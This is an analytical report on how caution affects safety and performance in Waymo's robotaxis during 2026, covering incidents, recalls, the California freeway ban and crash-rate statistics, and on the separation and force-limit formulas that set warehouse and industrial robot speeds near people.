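California has since set time limits for companies to respond to emergency crews. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules on 28 April. Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also electronically order a company to direct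 its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. These rules directly address the complaint San Francisco's firefighters made in 2023. Whether companies can meet the limits in a citywide emergency depends on the same staff and networks that a power cut strains.

### When the remote answer is wrong

A remote assistant can answer promptly and still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report on an investigation that was still open.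 Five other vehicles passed the bus, one of them right behind the Waymo car, and nobody was hurt.

The car's first reaction was cautious and correct, but the human check reversed it. Waymo's recall a month earlier had addressed a different fault, so the car could still pass a bus even if the new software worked as intended.

A better design might treat the assistant's answer as evidence rather than permission. Suppose the car's software is 90% sure that the bus's signals are active, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is still about 16%. If passing an active bus does 100 times as much harm as waiting needlessly, then by the rule for false alarms the car should wait whenever that chance is above about 1%. A second "no" from an assistant who judged the scene independently would lower the chance to 0.4%. Getting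 the second opinion might take another half minute. That delay matters little for an empty car on an ordinary morning, but asking twice would double the load on staff in a power cut.

### Speed near a school and on flooded roads

Later that month, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle. Waymo said its car braked from about 27 km/h to less than 10 km/h before the impact and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations.

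Waymo's comparison covers how quickly the car reacted, but the car's speed beforehand also mattered. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that started at 25 km/h and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the child. Driving that much slower adds about two and a half seconds over 200 metres. A safe speed is easier to choose in hindsight, since a child who ran out a little closer would have required an even lower one. But an ordinary caution setting could have made a difference more directly here than in the other cases, and the risk on a street full of parents and children at drop-off time justifies slowing down.

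Waymo's cars were not cautious enough around floodwater on higher-speed roads. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on these roads, its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they possibly could not get through. While it worked on a permanent fix, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service, which NHTSA acknowledged as an interim remedy. These changes narrowed the operational design domain, so riders lose trips on some days when the roads would have been passable.

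### Freeway work zones in spring 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Freeways make trips much faster, but mistakes there happen at high speed, and stopping in a lane is dangerous. Road works cause particular trouble because cones and temporary signs override the lanes on the map.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", as quoted by The Washington Times (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next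 day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which could occur separately or together. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding a different hazard on the freeway. A car could therefore enter a closed lane because it was trying to avoid something else, such as a vehicle merging beside it. Making the car more cautious about every hazard equally would not fix the second problem, because it would still rank the hazards in the wrong order.

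The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is a sensible precaution, because a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 53 metres to stop from 105 km/h but less than eight from 40 km/h. If there is no work zone, driving at the lower speed adds about 28 seconds over half a kilometre. The car also becomes a slow obstacle in fast traffic, so it shouldn't do this often.

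Waymo also improved its information on planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. Remote help comes late, because a car at 105 km/h covers almost 900 metres in the half minute an assistant might take to answer.

Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported rides returning in late July.

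### The freeway ban of November 2026

The incidents continued after the changes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Such events were still too common for a fleet of this size, but without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, we can't tell whether the June software made them rarer.

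Two incidents in the Bay Area led up to Waymo's ban from California freeways. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives these dates and describes a widely shared video of the second incident.

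A Waymo car briefly used the shoulder while trying to get past a traffic break. In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, often so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by one after first moving to California but staying behind the police car anyway. Hogan sees such situations as the hard part of automated driving, because people read each other's intentions as well as the rules of the road.

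That manoeuvre was bold, but a larger following distance or a lower speed probably wouldn't have prevented it. Overtaking a slow vehicle on a freeway is normal, so the car had to recognise that the police were deliberately closing the road and that it shouldn't drive into the empty space ahead of them. A rule never to pass a police car with its lights on would have worked here, but elsewhere it would leave robotaxis stuck behind every patrol car parked at the roadside, causing the sort of blockage that angered San Francisco's firefighters.

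On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The order applied to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. He said this had continued after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the incidents of 18 May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

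The ban became public on 17 November, and Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the company as replying that safety was the foundation of its work and that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Potter quotes a statement in which Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with the state to return to the freeways.

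Waymo is right that nobody was hurt, but that is weak evidence about how dangerous these events are. With no injuries in eleven events, the true injury rate could still be almost one in four, at 95% confidence. The company's good overall crash record is also weak evidence, because an average over many millions of miles is a poor measure of the risk in a closed lane. The DMV's strongest point is that the incidents recurred after Waymo had reported a fix. The cars may still have been able to detect and avoid workers in the closed lanes, though, and Hogan thought the car at the traffic break would probably not have hit anyone.

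Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day. Both appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision and concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car apparently failed to stay stopped. Like the Uber car in Tempe, it seems to have given too little weight to what it had detected moments before. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

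The closed-lane recall still had no permanent remedy on 30 November, when Rivers reported that Waymo was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. Staying off freeways removes the risk of driving into a closed freeway lane but reduces performance considerably. A 30-kilometre trip that takes 18 minutes at 100 km/h takes 45 minutes on city streets at 40 km/h, and the slower route adds risks from junctions, cyclists and pedestrians.

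To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars. It can therefore still gain experience with closures there, but the Tempe crash showed that the safety of such testing depends on the person at the wheel paying attention.

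## Are cautious robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Individual incidents show how a robotaxi can fail, but not whether robotaxis crash more often than human drivers do. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do on city streets. The evidence on deaths is far weaker, and the main comparisons leave out freeways. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors.

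### The Insurance Institute's study

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares robotaxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. Until 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. People generally have to report a crash only if it injures somebody or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

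The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents away from public roads, incidents with a person driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. That left 736. They read the company's description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. An airbag deployment always counted, but a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene usually did not.

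They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted all 159. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these crashes, 64 of them with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in those years, while people drove 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. The table gives crashes per million miles, excluding freeways.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Waymo injury rate | Human injury rate |
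|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 0 | 1.42 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | 0.28 | 1.49 |

The Austin result means little, because human drivers would also have had about two crashes over the same distance. Gaps in the human crash records may explain much of why Waymo's result looks weaker in San Francisco. More than half of the recorded human crashes there caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that minor crashes are less likely to be recorded in San Francisco. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than that of human drivers, close to the 81% reduction across all four cities.

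The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which reports to count. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 reports, and counting all of them would put their rate at 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. To reach the human rate, the researchers would have had to count 203 of the 372 instead of 64, and an error that large seems unlikely. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of the crashes they had marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. If those percentages also hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of the 372 crashes. Using 83 instead of 64 would still put Waymo's rate about 59% below the human rate.

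### Do cautious cars get hit from behind?

A common objection to cautious driving is that a car that brakes early or stops unexpectedly is more likely to be hit from behind. Early evidence seemed to support this. Fortune (2015) reported a University of Michigan study in which other drivers rear-ended self-driving cars 50% more often than ordinary ones.

Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 0.26 times per million miles, 40% below the rate of 0.43 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only 13 crashes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the difference could still be chance.

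Crashes in which the car is hit from behind nevertheless make up a larger share of Waymo's total, about 20% compared with 11% for human drivers. Over a distance in which human drivers have 100 crashes, including 11 of these, Waymo's cars would have about 32, including six. The share is larger because other crashes fall even more. For example, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than people did and had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. A car that never made a mistake would have only the crashes that other people caused, and most of those might be rear-end collisions.

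More recent Waymo data cover 271 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes that injured someone, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. But the human figure includes both vehicles in each collision, so the driver was in front in roughly half of those 169 cases, or about 85. Waymo's cars rarely hit anyone from behind, so they were probably in front in nearly all of their 88. By this rough estimate, Waymo's cars are hit from behind in injury crashes about as often as human-driven cars are.

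Waymo's caution doesn't seem to make rear-end crashes more common than they are for human drivers, but its 40% advantage may be partly luck. Less cautious driving might lead to even fewer of these crashes.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those 48 happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where a less cautious car would also have had to wait. In another 13 the Waymo was moving, and in six it was giving way to somebody. A few may have happened after the Waymo braked needlessly. In one, Waymo said its car stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby, but there may not have been one.

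The same review found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. This finding covers only serious crashes, not the times the cars drove past closed freeway lanes or stopped school buses without hitting anyone.

### Waymo's own figures

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reported the company's latest comparison in September 2026, with data to the end of June. Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer, which implies about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. It also reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was at junctions, where 15 crashes caused injuries compared with an expected 404.

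Waymo counts every injury crash its cars report, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it takes police records from the same counties, raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report, and weights the rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they raise the human rate substantially. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes multiplies the rate by only about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is presumably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo concentrates on dense city streets.

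The choice of benchmark mainly affects how large Waymo's advantage is, rather than whether it has one. Raising IIHS's human rate for all four cities by the same allowance gives about 2.2 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 69% lower.

Waymo's injury figures also look better because some of its cars were empty when they crashed. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, so there were fewer people to hurt. About 45% of the crashes with people on board caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 19% of the crashes with an empty car. If the empty cars' crashes had been as harmful as the others, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anybody is on board, and its airbag figures show a similar improvement.

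Other critics question what the data covers. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). That limits what the figures can predict about new places, but it doesn't make the comparison on those roads unfair.

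### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are rare enough that even 271 million miles is a small sample. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability (abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*).

The shortest test is to drive without any deaths. If deaths occur at random at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is e^(−λN). The human benchmark in this calculation is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly that dangerous would have a 5% chance of getting through N miles without a death when

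N = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Waymo's cars passed that distance in the summer of 2026, but people had died in crashes involving them. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas injury lawyer's account, lists three such crashes up to August. In San Francisco in January 2025, a Waymo that had stopped at a red light was involved in a multi-vehicle collision. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* concluded that Waymo was not to blame. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and a second vehicle then struck him. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man crossing the street and pushed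 him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to the police account in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*.

These deaths should count even though other drivers seem to have started the crashes, because the human rate also includes people killed by someone else's mistake. With three deaths, the same test requires about 711 million miles.

A fairer comparison counts the vehicles involved in fatal crashes on similar roads. The 1.09 figure counts deaths on all American roads, but one fatal crash can involve several vehicles. In the four cities IIHS studied, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. The table compares Waymo's record with that rate. Its later mileages are estimates that assume Waymo kept driving about four million miles a week, the pace implied by the rise from the 220 million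 miles that Waymo (2026) reported for the end of March.

| Up to | Waymo's miles | Fatal crashes | Expected at the human rate | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2026 | 271 million | 2 | 6.0 | 6% |
| End of August 2026 | about 305 million | 3 | 6.7 | 10% |
| Early December 2026, if no more | about 360 million | 3 | 7.9 | 4% |
| Early December 2026, if one more | about 360 million | 4 | 7.9 | 10% |

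Waymo's cars have probably been in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would have been, but a single crash can move the result across the usual 5% significance threshold. The last row is a real possibility because on 16 November a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix, and one person was taken to hospital with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

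Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its figure of 95% fewer serious crashes combines deaths with serious injuries, and it implies only about three such crashes by the end of June. Two of those were presumably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe, so the figure doesn't show a 95% reduction in deaths.

### Harm that crash rates leave out

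A robotaxi can also cause a crash without touching another vehicle. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US Route 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 4.5 metres onto the road below. Understanding AI reports that two people in the truck complained of back pain.

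Waymo's comparison leaves out this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. Police records also leave out human drivers whose cars weren't touched, so the comparison is consistent. But Waymo says its figures cover the danger from cars that stop unexpectedly because they include collisions with a stopped Waymo, and they leave out collisions between two other drivers trying to avoid one. Adding these crashes would hardly change the overall rate, since only two of the 78 crashes in Understanding AI's review involved no contact with the Waymo. The omission matters more for judging caution, because stopping in the wrong place is the mistake most likely to hurt people without contact.

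Other harms involve no crash. The San Francisco Fire Department's count of 55 incidents in 2023 remains one of the few measures of how often robotaxis get in emergency crews' way. The count is hard to turn into a rate because it combines Cruise's and Waymo's cars, and only Waymo publishes the mileage needed. In Austin, the school district reported another Waymo passing a stopped school bus two days after the January 2026 incident that the NTSB is investigating. Crash rates don't include such violations unless someone is hit, and they also leave out slow trips and the cars that blocked San Francisco's streets during the December 2025 power cut.

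By its own figures, Waymo avoids about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. If an average injury crash is as bad as 5,000 hours of lost time, delays to passengers and other road users would have to total roughly 56 seconds per mile to cancel that benefit, or nearly five minutes on a five-mile trip. Delays of that size seem unlikely on an ordinary day, though the threshold depends on how one values an injury. An average also hides the worst cases, since a two-minute delay to an ambulance can do far more harm than the same delay to a commuter.

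### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators

Companies have to report crashes to the federal government, but not how far their cars drive. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. Without mileage, crash counts are a poor measure of safety. Waymo's cars were in 1,200 of the 1,434 automated-driving crashes that Reyes counted in federal data for June 2025 to July 2026, but they also drove far more miles than most competitors' cars.

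Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. It removes almost all important details from its reports, including the description of what happened, so outsiders can't check how serious a crash was or what the car did. A period without injury crashes also proves little without knowing how many miles the cars drove. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin, where Tesla runs its service, have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Tesla's cars would need to drive more than 900,000 miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is lower.

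Zoox, which carries passengers in Las Vegas, reported five injury crashes over the same months, some of them with a safety driver on board. In one, a Zoox braked because an oncoming car accelerated abruptly, and the driver behind ran into it. In another, a Zoox stopped in a crosswalk to let an oncoming car turn, and a scooter rider crossing against the light hit its back corner. Both resemble the crashes in which Waymo's cars stopped for others, but five crashes are too few to show a pattern.

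China's largest robotaxi service, Baidu's Apollo Go, may be comparable to Waymo's in size. It announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. But the Chinese government doesn't publish crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that its censors remove posts about automated cars crashing or having problems. A failure in early April was too large to hide. Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

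### How much of the benefit comes from caution?

Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many ways besides caution. They don't drink, look at phones or fall asleep, and their sensors cover every direction. A University of San Francisco researcher told KQED that they also keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). Any of these differences could reduce crashes. The 85% drop in single-vehicle crashes, for instance, could come from never dozing off or from taking bends slowly.

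The human benchmark makes the problem worse because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Suppose that sober, attentive people crash half as often as the average driver, or about two times per million miles. Waymo's rate in the IIHS study would then be 37% below theirs, rather than 68% below the average driver's. Nobody can do this calculation with real numbers, because police record crashes involving drunk drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive driver in simulated conflicts, but says that, for the same reason, it can't produce a matching crash rate.

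Waymo's switch to more assertive driving in 2025 offers a partial test. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reports that its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over 96 million miles up to June of that year. The cumulative reduction was 82% a year later, which implies a reduction of about 83% over the miles driven in between. There is therefore no sign that more assertive driving caused more injuries, which suggests that some of the earlier caution was unnecessary or that better software made up for its loss. But Waymo also changed its software and expanded its service during that year, and without figures for waiting times before and after the switch, we can't tell how much performance the cars gained.

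An experiment could isolate the effect of caution on safety. Waymo could run the same software with two different safety margins, assign cars to each at random, and compare the results. If the smaller margin caused 50% more injury crashes, about 117 million miles in each group would probably be enough to detect the increase. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 2.5 billion miles in each group, or more than 20 years of driving at Waymo's pace in spring 2026. Counting near misses instead would be much faster, but researchers would need to know how reliably near misses predict injuries. Deliberately giving some cars a smaller margin would also be hard to justify, because those cars might hit more people.

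The acceptable delay depends on how much of the reduction in injuries comes from caution. If all of it does, the limit would be 56 seconds per mile by the earlier calculation. If only a tenth does, and the rest comes from attention, sobriety and better sensors, the limit would be less than six seconds per mile, and a car could easily use that up by hesitating at one junction.

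## How do warehouses balance robot speed against worker safety?

A warehouse operator can work out how much caution its robots need more easily than a robotaxi company can. It controls the building, knows who works there, and can change a robot's speed or clearance and then compare output and injuries. Injury records from Amazon's warehouses also show that when robots bring goods faster, the people who handle those goods can hurt themselves keeping up, which keeping robots at a safe distance doesn't prevent.

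Operators can keep robots behind a fence, let them share the floor with people but slow or stop when someone comes near, or allow them to touch people with limited force. A fence lets robots carry heavy loads at full speed, but it takes up floor space, and the robots lose many trips whenever a person goes inside. If 200 robots each make 60 trips an hour and a worker goes in for five minutes to fetch a fallen box, stopping every robot means 1,000 fewer trips. Closing only a tenth of the floor means about 100 fewer, provided the other robots can drive around it.

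### The separation formula

Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with a distance. The robot must always be far enough away to stop before an approaching person could reach it. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a formula for this distance in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, moved the formula into a binding annex. It can be written as

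S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + D_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes T_r seconds to react and T_s seconds to stop, and travels D_s metres while stopping. C is the distance a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The table uses a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and total allowances of 0.3 metres. Both robots brake at the same steady rate.

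| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s, stops in 0.3 s | Robot at 2 m/s, stops in 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walk while the robot reacts and stops | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 2.22 m |

Doubling the robot's speed nearly doubles the distance it must keep from people, and the circle of floor that people must stay out of grows from 4.4 to 15.5 square metres. The robot's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, as with RSS on the road. But about half of each required distance comes from assuming that the person is walking straight at the robot. If the person were standing at a bench, the faster robot would need only 1.10 metres.

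The distance the formula gives therefore depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes a robot arm that moves at up to 0.3 m/s near people's hands. The paper assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With the paper's other values and steady braking, the formula gives about 0.35 metres, but it would give about 0.53 metres if people approached at 1.6 m/s.

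### A larger safety zone can mean more stops

The formula sets a minimum distance for each speed, but the operator still has to choose the speed. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) that the fastest setting isn't always the most productive. A faster robot needs a larger protective field, the area in which a person's presence stops it. If that field extends into a walkway, people walking past will keep stopping the robot.

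Suppose a robot spends 20 seconds of each job moving at 2 m/s and 10 seconds gripping and releasing parts. With the values above, shrinking its field from 2.22 to 1.5 metres limits the robot to 1.33 m/s, so each job takes 40 seconds instead of 30. Each protective stop adds 15 seconds, and a quarter as many passers-by trigger the smaller field.

| People who enter the larger field per hour | Jobs per hour, larger field | Jobs per hour, smaller field |
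|---|---|---|
| 20 | 110 | 88 |
| 80 | 80 | 83 |
| 160 | 40 | 75 |

When engineers install a robot, they usually don't know how many people will walk past it, so they plan for the worst case. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walked in two working factory cells over several shifts, then replayed those movements to count how often each permitted safety field would have stopped the robot. In one cell, they then proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.74 to 1.44 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

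Every field they considered still met the separation requirement, so the gain came from removing waste without accepting more risk. A camera error could lead to a poor recommendation, but the installed scanner would still stop the robot. The 9% average comes from only two cells, and confidentiality agreements prevented most of the data from being published.

The team could not recruit a third company. Firms worried about data protection and were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey of German companies that install robots, in which 75% said that safety standards limited what collaborative robots could achieve. Only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation. Some excess caution may therefore persist because removing it takes more engineering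 time and paperwork than the apparent savings justify.

### Robots that drive among people

A mobile robot's protective field moves with it. A typical robot has a laser scanner that sweeps a beam just above the floor. The robot slows down if the scanner detects something in an outer warning field and stops if it detects something in the inner protective field. The controller switches to a longer field as the robot speeds up and usually bends the field towards the inside of a turn. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and the American standard ANSI/A3 R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots.

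A robot might react in 0.3 seconds, brake at only 1 m/s² so that its load doesn't topple, and keep a margin of 0.2 metres. Its protective field would have to be about half a metre long at 0.5 m/s, one metre at 1 m/s and 2.8 metres at 2 m/s. These lengths are enough for a person standing still. Allowing for someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s would raise the 2 m/s figure to about 6.5 metres, and in a busy aisle somebody would nearly always be that close.

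Protective stops delay a robot because it has to brake, wait and speed up again. If a robot travelling at 2 m/s waits three seconds, it loses five seconds in all. Slowing to 1 m/s for four metres adds about 2.5 seconds, so an early slowdown saves time only if it prevents a full stop more than half the time.

A simple scanner also can't tell a person from a pallet that sticks out into the aisle, so the robot may wait for the pallet to move. Tidy aisles and separate walkways can therefore improve throughput without changing the robot. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a part of the R15.08 standard published in 2026 sets out users' responsibilities for safe operation in their own buildings. Earlier parts cover the robot itself and fleets.

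### Robots that may touch people

Power and force limiting allows only contact that is too weak to injure anyone. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes a table of force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The table distinguishes between a brief blow that lets the person recoil and clamping that traps a hand or arm. It is only guidance, but installers must now measure the forces and pressures of contact.

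*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The body region acts like a spring, and the energy of the collision must not compress it past the permitted force. That gives

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

where F_max is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body region, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body region.

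Suppose the force limit for a blow to the chest is 280 newtons, the chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and its effective mass is 40 kg. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may then move at up to 0.63 m/s. If it picks up a 20 kg box, the speed limit falls to 0.43 m/s. The arm needs no empty floor around it, but its speed and payload are restricted at all times unless it can detect when nobody is near. A sharp tool or an exposed head can lower the speed limit much further.

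Hartmann and colleagues conclude that jobs requiring higher speeds will often do better with separation monitoring or a fence. Some installations combine separation monitoring with force limits. With the values used here for an unloaded arm, force limiting allows a higher speed than separation monitoring when the person is within about 0.9 metres, and a lower speed beyond that. A robot that switched between them could keep working slowly beside a person and speed up when the person walked away.

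### Keeping farther away and finishing sooner

A robot can sometimes be both safer and faster if it chooses a better path. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people work on a shared task with a robot that adapted its movements to theirs and with one that always took the shortest path. People working with the adaptive robot finished 5.57% faster and were 15.1% farther from it, and the robot spent 17.3% less time idle. When the robot took the shortest path, it and the person apparently got in each other's way, so a detour took less time than waiting.

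Planning around people doesn't save time in every job. Chuy, Sapra and colleagues (2023) tested three planners with 18 people who worked in the same space as a robot but on a different task. One planner kept the robot as far from the person as possible, one took the shortest path, and one balanced several aims. The balanced planner's movements took longer. Planning around people probably saves the most time when the person and the robot would otherwise have to wait for each other.

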